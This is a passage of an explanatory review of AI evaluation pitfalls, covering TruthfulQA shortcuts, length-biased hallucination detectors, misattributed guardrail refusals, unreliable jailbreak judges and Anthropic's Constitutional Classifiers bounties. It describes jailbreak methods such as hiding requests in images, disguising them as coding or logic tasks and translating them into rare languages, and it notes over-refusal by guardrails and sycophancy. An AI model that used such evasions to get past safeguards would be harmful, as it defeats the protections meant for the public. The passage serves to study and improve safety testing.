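| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Examples and intervention | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

Putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention, and adding the intervention to those examples gained only about 2 more points. The paper reports this stronger baseline in a table, but its abstract mentions only the doubling.

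The method seems to have found something that isn't specific to TruthfulQA. With the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B improved by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points on three other multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Its multiple-choice gain on TruthfulQA was only 3.1 points when half of the questions were available for finding directions. The large gains appeared only when the model wrote its own answers and another model judged them. Li and colleagues checked some of these judgments by hand, without knowing which answers came from the altered model, and found that the judge slightly overestimated truthfulness.

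Other groups soon proposed their own methods. *Representation Engineering* (2023) claimed a state-of-the-art result on TruthfulQA for methods that work with a model's internal representations. *DoLa* (2023) aimed to make answers more factual by contrasting the predictions of different layers as the model chooses each word.

### What re-tests of steering methods found

Researchers call such methods *steering* because they change a model's behavior while it is running, without retraining it. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) re-tested inference-time intervention on Llama 2 7B Chat, along with contrastive activation addition, which derives its adjustment from pairs of multiple-choice answers. For each behavior, they used 50 open-ended prompts with continuations by GPT-4 that either showed the behavior or didn't, and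 measured how likely the model was to produce each continuation before and after steering.

Inference-time intervention still worked when Pres and colleagues tested it. It made the least likely truthful continuations more likely and the most likely false ones less likely, by 0.08 each on a rescaled logarithmic scale. Contrastive activation addition did worse than earlier papers had reported. For example, it was supposed to make the model willing to let people change it. The steered model agreed to speak more formally when the question offered "yes" and "no" options, so a multiple-choice score would have counted the method as a success, but when asked the same question without the options, the model replied that it could not change its tone without authorization.

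This result only modestly supports inference-time intervention. The unsteered model already preferred most of the truthful continuations, and the test did not measure how many false answers the model would write. The test also used only 50 prompts and one model. GPT-4's wording may differ from anything Llama would produce.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original papers had each used a few models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The original results could still be correct for the original models, but they were a poor basis for expecting the methods to work in general.

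Results can also vary from one question to the next. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that steering often helps on average but has little effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. It also tends to work worse when the prompt differs from those used to find the direction. Both problems are easy to miss if researchers report only an average score on one benchmark.

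### Answering with the question hidden

In January 2025, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The tree uses two tricks. The first is to rule out any option that implies another, since only one option can be correct. For example, when one option is that water can be turned into wine and another is that Jesus turned water into wine, the second must be wrong because it would make the first true as well. The other trick is to pick the odd one out, because several of the false answers often resemble each other. The tree uses whichever trick leaves fewer options and guesses among them.

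Turner worked through 256 questions, on which random guessing would get 22.4%. The 79.6% assumes the system applies both tricks perfectly, and Turner later said it might be slightly too high because of an error in labeling the answers. When Turner had a Gemini model apply the tricks, it scored 66.6%. This is the better estimate of what a real system could do, and it is still above the 60% GPT-4 scored at its release.

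TruthfulQA's creators agreed that the weakness was real and explained how it arose. They had written several paraphrases of many answers to help people judge free-form responses. In their own multiple-choice test, the model never saw the options together, so it could not compare them. The tricks became possible when other researchers later began listing all the options in the prompt. The creators released a *binary-choice* version, with one true and one false answer per question, and tried to match the two answers in format and length.

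The creators also checked whether models had been using the tricks. If the extra options gave the answer away, capable models should have done better on the old version than on the new one. Nearly all did worse on the old version, and scores on the two versions were closely correlated. They concluded that earlier results were probably valid.

Their evidence rules out heavy use of the tricks but not moderate use. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 75% on the binary version and about 61% on the old one, because guessing between two options is easier. The tricks would have to give it more than about 36% of the answers it didn't know for it to score higher on the old version. If they gave it a quarter of those answers, its score on the old version would rise to about 71%, which is still below 75%, so it would pass the creators' check.

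### Six surface cues

The binary version removed the tricks that depend on comparing several wrong answers. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that its true and false answers still look different. They described each answer by six *surface cues*:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "No"
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "may"
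- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

They then trained logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, to label each answer true or false from these six numbers. They gave it neither the question nor the words of the answer. They trained it on four fifths of the 790 pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until it had labeled every answer. It was right 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Negation was the most useful cue. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

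In September 2026, the classifier's score of 68.9% was higher than those of 16 of the 18 models on llm-stats, a public leaderboard for TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues compare it with the top score there in May, 66.9% for Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, but warn that the two figures measure different things. The models on the leaderboard answer questions, while the classifier only sorts finished answers into two groups, after training on labeled answers from the same dataset. A language model taking the test zero-shot hasn't had that training, so it may not have learned that "No" is a good guess. The classifier's result shows that someone could reach a typical leaderboard score without any knowledge of the subject, but not that the models on the leaderboard did so.

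Negation is also a partly legitimate cue. If a question asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the true answer is naturally "No". Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that negation should not reveal so much about the right answer in a general test of truthfulness. They seem right, since a model would gain nothing by being contrary on a test with equal numbers of true and false beliefs.

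A more powerful classifier, a small language model trained on the answer options alone, reached 83% on the binary version in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Some of that score probably reflects real knowledge, since a model can recognize that "Vaccines cause autism" is false without seeing the question. The six cues contain no such knowledge, so the lower score they produced is clearer evidence of a flaw. Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write its own answer and using another model to check it against a reference, which leaves no options to exploit.

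### Why the rankings mostly survived

Namjoo and colleagues repaired the binary version by removing pairs. Their procedure gives each pair a score,

b = sum of |β| × |gap| over the cues on which the pair follows the overall pattern,

where β is the weight that the classifier puts on a cue and the gap is the difference between the two answers on that cue. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the classifier is close to guessing. It then puts back any pair that it can without raising the classifier's performance above the limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was right 52.2% of the time.

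They then ranked 14 open-weight models on the full set and on the cleaned one. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915. This is calculated as

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is how many places a model moves between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that no model moves. With 14 models, 0.915 corresponds to a typical move of about 1.7 places.

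A cue can raise scores a lot without affecting the ranking much. If every model gained 5 points from preferring answers that start with "No", removing that advantage would lower every score but keep the order the same. The order would change only if some models relied on the cues more than others. The two sets also share 476 pairs, which makes their rankings similar. When Namjoo and colleagues picked 476 pairs at random, the average correlation with the full set was 0.961, and 8% of the random sets had a correlation below 0.915. The cleaning therefore changed the ranking slightly more than random removal usually does, but not by enough to rule out chance.

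The 14 models also vary widely in ability, from distilgpt2, a very small model from the GPT-2 era, to Qwen2.5-14B. Only a large change in the test would reorder models that far apart, so the result is less reassuring for comparing two leading models whose scores differ by one point.

The cues had a larger effect on classifiers trained on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues used nine language models to turn each answer into a vector, and trained a simple truth classifier on each model's vectors. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the cues usually found in true ones. With vectors from Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full set was right only 26.7% of the time, far below chance, so it had largely learned the style of true answers. Training on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the new pairs,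 and none changed significantly on 131 ordinary pairs.

This matters for inference-time intervention, which uses the same sort of classifier to choose attention heads and takes its "truthful" directions from the average difference between true and false TruthfulQA answers. Some of those directions may partly represent negation or hedging. The gains on other tests suggest they also represent something more useful. Repeating the experiment with the cleaned pairs would help separate the two.

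Cleaning a test this way can lead to overfitting. The procedure keeps removing pairs until one classifier fails on six cues, so the 52.2% is little evidence about other cues. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the cleaned set is free of shortcuts.

### Truthfulness or general ability

Even a model that uses no shortcuts may score higher on TruthfulQA because it knows more. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, the weighted average that varies most across models, and compared it with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

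For the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the correlation with capability was 81.2% among chat models, and the correlation with the computing power used in training was 83.1%. Among *base models*, which have had no training to act as an assistant, the correlation with capability was 69.7%. For comparison, pairs of the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, although we should expect a combined score to correlate more strongly than a single test does.

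Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model in the usual way, report a record score on TruthfulQA and describe the model as more honest. This would not work with every safety benchmark. On a test of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, more capable chat models tended to do worse (a correlation of −66.8%).

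Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2021, when larger models were less truthful. TruthfulQA's creators attribute part of the change to companies training their chat models to avoid falsehoods, and point out that base models score well below chat models of similar ability. They also argue that truthfulness requires both knowing the facts and being inclined to state them. If every company trained its models equally well to state the facts, differences in score would come mostly from knowledge, even though the training had made all the models more truthful.

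The correlation also applies only to comparisons between models. Alpaca has the same size and training with or without the intervention, so general ability can't explain the gain. The criticism is strongest for new model announcements and weakest for a method that researchers test on one model with a proper baseline.

### Detectors that measure length

A *hallucination* is a fluent but false answer. A hallucination detector scores each answer on how likely it is to be false. The usual measure of its performance is the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

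To calculate the AUC, researchers must first decide which answers are false. Many have relied on ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and labeled any answer below 0.3 a hallucination. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". One of the reply's six words matches, and the reply contains the whole reference, so

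ROUGE = 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29.

The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination because it is a full sentence. A detector that gives high scores to long answers will then appear good at finding falsehoods.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much this matters. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions from three datasets, then scored several detectors against ROUGE labels and again against labels from a language-model judge. The table shows the AUC for four detectors, first for Mistral on questions from Google searches and then for Llama averaged over all three datasets.

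| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.638 |

Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. Eigenscore and eRank measure patterns in the model's internal representations.

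Janiak and colleagues describe the fall in perplexity's score from 0.852 to 0.584 as a drop of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure. Measured from the original score, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage conveys the loss well, because a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. Perplexity scored 0.352 above guessing with the ROUGE labels and only 0.084 above with the judge's labels, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

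The table was chosen to include the largest drop, and the results for Llama are more mixed. Perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the judge's labels, so the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. Eigenscore and eRank had the clearest losses for both models, and both were also strongly correlated with answer length (0.76 to 0.89).

Janiak and colleagues had themselves adapted eRank to detect hallucinations. With ROUGE labels, it scored highest of all the detectors on the Google questions for both models. They could have presented it as a new state-of-the-art method by a measure that other researchers already accepted, but they reported that much of its advantage came from the labels.

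The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made mistakes. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample that deliberately included many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE labeled hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of the answers the judge labeled hallucinations. ROUGE would probably do better on an ordinary sample, but the judge was clearly better.

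### Length as a baseline

Since length had helped the detectors, Janiak and colleagues tried using it alone. They had the model answer each question ten times and took the average length of the answers as the score. With the judge's labels and a few example answers in the prompt, this baseline had an average AUC of 0.713 for Mistral. Of the other detectors they tested, only semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.732. For Llama, the average length scored 0.721, well behind perplexity at 0.784 and semantic entropy at 0.773.

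Length is therefore a strong baseline, but it doesn't replace the best detectors. It may also be a real sign of a false answer, because false answers tended to be longer even when the judge did the labeling. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model that has made an error often goes on to elaborate on it. If false answers really are longer, it is legitimate for a detector to use length, but its developers may believe it has found something deeper, and it will fail on a model that gives short false answers.

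A language-model judge doesn't fully remove the problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias the detector and the labels share distorts the AUC in a consistent direction. For example, a judge and a detector might both respond to a confident writing style. More data would not correct the distortion, because it isn't random.

On some benchmarks, the correct and false answers themselves differ in length. HaluEval pairs correct answers with false ones written by a language model. In its question-answering part, the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The six surface cues from the TruthfulQA study separate false answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.715 on TruthfulQA. A rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters false is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 62.6%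 of the time when asked to judge whether the answers were correct.

Other benchmarks have inherited the flaw. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval, and Namjoo and colleagues found that the cues work almost as well on those (0.971). On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with false ones written by a language model, the cues reach an AUC of 0.821, and length alone accounts for only part of that. Reusing a dataset saves a lot of work and makes results comparable, so the flaw could spread this way without anyone trying to inflate a score, though checking for it would have required little more than counting words.

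*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on 12 open models and six datasets. A baseline that used only text similarity, and no information from inside the model, got near-perfect scores on some widely used benchmarks. After the study controlled for flaws in the benchmarks' construction, most established detectors performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and DRIFT, two classifiers trained on labeled examples of a model's internal representations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu developed DRIFT themselves, so another group still needs to check its result. SAPLMA's result is stronger evidence that a model's internal representations contain some usable sign of error, because they were testing someone else's method.

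## Guardrails credited with the model's own refusals

A guardrail can get credit for refusals it didn't make. Researchers usually test it together with the model it protects, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests. Published scores normally cover the whole system, so a reader can't tell how many of the refusals came from the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's and found that the guardrail's share could be almost anything, depending on the text testers gave it.

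### Counting who refused

When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal message and the model never receives the request. No response can therefore count as both a block and a refusal by the model. Zhang and colleagues found the blocks by searching saved responses for the exact message, and had a language-model judge identify refusals among the rest. The guardrail's share is

share = B / (B + M),

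where B is the number of blocks and M is the number of refusals by the model.

Researchers placed WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open-weight models that also accept images. They sent 100 harmful requests in each setting. In one setting, they put each request in an image. In the others, they disguised it as a programming task or a logic problem.

| What WildGuard received | Model and disguise | Blocks | Model refusals | WildGuard's share |
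|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text (request in an image) | Both models | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request | InternVL3, programming | 28 | 34 | 45% |
| The disguised request | InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% |
| The disguised request | Pixtral, programming | 28 | 35 | 44% |
| The disguised request | Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% |
| The original request | All four combinations | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

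In the second row, the system refused 28 + 34 = 62 requests, and WildGuard accounted for 28 of them, or 45%. Crediting all 62 refusals to WildGuard would more than double its apparent contribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary results table would describe all three settings in the same way.

An attacker can create the 0% setting by putting the request in an image. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests when they arrived as plain text and none when the same words arrived as an image. It also blocked none of 200 harmless image inputs, because it never received any of the images.

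With WildGuard, InternVL3 still refused 91 of the 100 image requests by itself. With a guardrail that can read images, the system refused all 100. The totals are similar, although WildGuard made none of the refusals and the other guardrail made 99. The difference between the guardrails was obvious on Pixtral, which refuses less often. Image attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with the guardrail that reads images.

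### Giving the guardrail the original request

In the 99% setting, the testers sent the disguised request to the model but gave WildGuard the original version. This can't happen in real use, because a guardrail receives only what the attacker sends.

The choice had a large effect on the attack success rate:

| Model and disguise | No guardrail | WildGuard given the disguised request | WildGuard given the original |
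|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, programming | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3, logic | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral, programming | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral, logic | 51% | 31% | 1% |

WildGuard actually lowered the rate by 9 to 20 points, though the smallest reduction was not statistically significant. In the unrealistic setting, it appeared to lower the rate by 38 to 59 points, about 2.5 to 6 times as much.

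Stronger attacks would not expose this error. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke filters using attacks designed for those filters, but both columns here use the same attack.

### From 63 points to 3

The largest gap involved ECSO, a defense for models that accept images. If a request includes an image, ECSO prompts the model to check whether its own first answer was harmful. If the model labels the answer harmful, ECSO has it describe the image and then answer the request again using only the description. If there is no image, ECSO returns the first answer unchanged.

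Zhang and colleagues attached an irrelevant image to each disguised request, which was enough to activate ECSO. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attack success fell from 68% without the image to 5% with it, an apparent benefit of 63 percentage points. But ECSO's internal prompts contained the original, undisguised request. When they contained the disguised version instead, the benefit was 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

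Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the harm check would account for most of any gap like this, because ECSO decides in that step whether to replace the first answer. They tested the prediction on InternVL3 and Pixtral by giving the original, plainly worded request to one step at a time. Giving it to the harm check made no clear difference. With the programming disguise, giving it to the final step, where the model answers the request again, lowered attack success by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other. Much of the 63 points therefore probably came from the model's ordinary ability to refuse a plainly worded request.

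The 63-point and 3-point figures came from tests on different days, and commercial models can change in between. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both tests in a single round, the realistic benefit was 11 points, still not significant, and the gap between the two settings was about 50 points instead of 60. The gap also varied between models. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECSO's benefit was 27 points in the realistic setting and 24 in the other.

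Another defense, SemanticSmooth, was not affected. It rewords the incoming request several times and takes a majority vote among the answers. On InternVL3 with the programming disguise, it cut attack success from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version of the request the vote used. All the answers came from the disguised request, so using the original in the vote only affected which answer was selected.

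### How released code makes the mistake easy

The unrealistic setting can arise without cheating. ECSO's released code fills all its internal prompts from a single text field. That works when the attacker sends the benchmark's request as written, but the code cannot represent a disguised request separately from the original. Someone who faithfully adapts it to disguised attacks can therefore give ECSO the original request by accident. The program still runs normally and reports a low attack success rate.

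A widely used benchmark for attacks through images creates a similar risk because it stores the original request next to the attacker's text and doesn't label which is which.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the released code of four other projects and found no published score that this mistake had inflated. One project stored the original request but never used it. Another checked only the model's output, so the mistake could not occur, and a third kept the two texts in separate, documented fields. The only confirmed case is in their own testing of ECSO, and the 63-point figure is theirs, not the ECSO developers'. They have not shown that the mistake is common, only that it is easy to make.

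A developer who made this mistake might not look for it, because people tend to check disappointing results more carefully than good ones. Running the count on saved responses takes almost no effort and would reveal the problem.

### What the share does not measure

Zhang and colleagues measured whether refusals came from the guardrail or the model, which does not establish whether the system as a whole was safe. A system whose guardrail does nothing may still be safe because the model refuses. They also say they are not claiming that these defenses are badly designed.

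A high share doesn't mean that a guardrail prevented much harm either. When the requests arrived as plain text, WildGuard blocked every one on both models, for a share of 100%. This cut attack success from 45% to zero on Pixtral, but only from 5% to zero on InternVL3, which would have refused nearly all the requests anyway. To measure the benefit, testers have to run the same attacks on the model without the guardrail.

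WildGuard's share of the refusals also depends on what counts as a refusal. In 13 of the 34 model refusals in the worked example, the model refused but then partly answered, so the response also contained harmful material. Without those 13, WildGuard's share rises from 45% to 57%. The guardrail therefore made a minority of the refusals for the logic disguise under either definition, but for the programming disguise only if partly answered refusals count.

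### Judges that count empty answers as successes

The choice of judge can change the score as much as the choice of text. Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same saved responses from the ECSO tests. All four found that attack success fell when the image was attached, but their rates differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed mainly about answers that set up the structure of a harmful program without the harmful part.

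Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, raised this concern about jailbreak research in general. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent. Many judges counted any answer that did not refuse as a success, even if it was useless to an attacker.

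Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model rate each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer rated 0.25 on both scores 0.25, whereas a judge that only checks for refusals would give it the maximum score.

Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores with the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

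| Judge | Average overestimate | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues claim state-of-the-art agreement with people for StrongREJECT, but its lead over HarmBench's classifier, which came out at about the same time, is small. The gap between those two and the older judges matters much more.

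The paper also explains why the older judges went wrong. The attacks that best stopped models from refusing also tended to make their answers worse. This happened even with Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so the attacks themselves must have made its answers worse. GPT-4o also did worse on harmless exam questions reworded by the same attacks.

The problem persists. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models. Translating prompts into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% when it was scored by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. This attack ranked first of the eight by the first two measures and last by the third.

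Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels, so the disagreement alone doesn't establish which judge was right. But they read the 50 answers that the classifier's selection step had chosen for one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. On another attack, the classifier found no successes, while the StrongREJECT instructions gave a success rate of 37.3%.

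### Six judges compared with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two existing datasets. One has 400 answers. The other has 330, all from GPT-4o mini, and leaves out refusals, which are the easy cases.

JADES splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched people's most often, on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier was third. The judges from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse. Mu used the same language model for every judge except HarmBench's, so differences between the other five come mainly from their instructions and procedures.

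JADES beat StrongREJECT by only about 11 answers on the first dataset and 7 on the second. JADES's developers also created the first dataset, so the judge and the dataset may reflect the same view of what counts as success. The second dataset came from a rival judge's developers, so JADES's result on it is better evidence.

These results are much more encouraging than those of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, perhaps because judges do well on familiar kinds of answers and badly on the unusual ones in that study. The study also released human-labeled answers for testing future judges.

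A judge can get the overall rate nearly right while making many errors. In the second dataset, people counted 73 of the 330 answers (22%) as successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted about 85 (26%). About 30 of those were wrong, and it missed about 18 real successes, so the errors partly canceled out. With a very good defense, there would be few real successes to miss, so the errors would not cancel. If none of the answers were harmful, a judge with the same rate of false alarms would report an attack success rate of about 12%, and JADES would report about 4%.

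### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. One, which they call *conceptual coherence*, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. They give the example of a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

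WildGuard's rates of 48% and 1% do not meet this condition. They estimate, respectively, how often a disguised attack gets past the system and how often it would do so if the disguise had no effect on the guardrail. Even a perfect judge and a much larger sample would not make the two rates comparable.

The other condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate must measure what it is supposed to. The test requests have to be harmful by the testers' own definition, and the judge has to apply that definition correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues found problems with the 160 "harmful" requests in a large published comparison. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model gets a worse safety score for answering such requests,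 even though answering them is reasonable.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

Guardrails need the same check, because a judge is unlikely to mark a fixed refusal message as harmful. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 10% of its answers as harmful. A guardrail that blocks half the requests at random would then cut the measured attack success rate from 10% to 5% without preventing any harm.

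## Defenses opened to outside testers

Most of the re-tests described so far came from researchers who picked their targets after the original papers appeared. A developer can instead invite outsiders to attack a defense and pay those who succeed. Software companies have long run similar programs, called *bug bounties*, for people who report security flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a bug bounty to test a guardrail called Constitutional Classifiers.

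### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guardrail should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, block help with buying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and reworded these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a language model invent further attacks. They also added ordinary harmless requests so the classifiers wouldn't learn to block too much.

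They trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. During training, the prediction at token t is

(1 − ω) × pₜ + ω × max(p₁, …, pₜ),

where pₜ is the classifier's estimate at that token and ω rises from 0 to 1. Separate estimates for each token make the early training stable. The highest estimate so far is closer to how the guardrail works in use, because one high estimate is enough to stop the answer for good.

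### A private bounty and a 44% refusal rate

Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need help with many steps and couldn't check the answers. A person with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues use a similar model but call it illustrative, since real steps are not independent or equally hard.

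They ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs. About 800 people applied, the team invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively participated over two months. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in answers from a model without safeguards. Each report could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the "over 3,000" hours in the abstract is cautious.

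None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, although Sharma and colleagues think the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models, which is good evidence that the classifiers helped.

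One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. It is reasonable to exclude this report when judging the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the error.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with this version took 23.7% more computing power than running the model alone. Another version, built with the same methods but covering the prototype's subject matter, refused about 1.74%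 of traffic.

On automated tests, the version that needed less computing power cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The team chose its two thresholds using its own set of jailbreak prompts, but two settings leave little room for overfitting to thousands of prompts. The larger problem is that the bounty tested one system and the low refusal rate was measured on another. The abstract distinguishes "early" from "enhanced" classifiers, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that people had spent 3,000 hours failing to break a guardrail that barely increased refusals.

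### Broken on the last two days of a public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. On February 5, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours.

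Nobody got past the defenses in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, while the other two had got answers to all eight questions using methods too narrow to count as universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The larger crowd may have helped, but the demonstration also probably used something close to the cheaper version, which was much less strict than the prototype tested in the private bounty. Its automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas most of those in the private bounty got a single retry after feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader, and that the company could update the classifiers after noticing a real attack.

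Anthropic first described the prototype as "robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming" (attacks by invited testers), but warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. After the demonstration, Anthropic added the results to the same page and concluded more modestly that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks", especially alongside other methods. A year later, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the successor, said that the first generation had "worked quite well" and cited the fall from 86% to 4.4%. That figure is accurate but comes from the automated test, the weaker of the two kinds of evidence.

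### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of the older design and tests of three newer ones. The *exchange classifier* judges each answer alongside the request that led to it. The *two-stage* system saves money by having a small classifier pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final system, the first stage is a probe of the model's internal representations, similar to the baseline in the Circuit Breakers paper. The probe uses very little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage.

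Participants could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one got it to answer all eight. Compute use is scaled so that the older design equals 100.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
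|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

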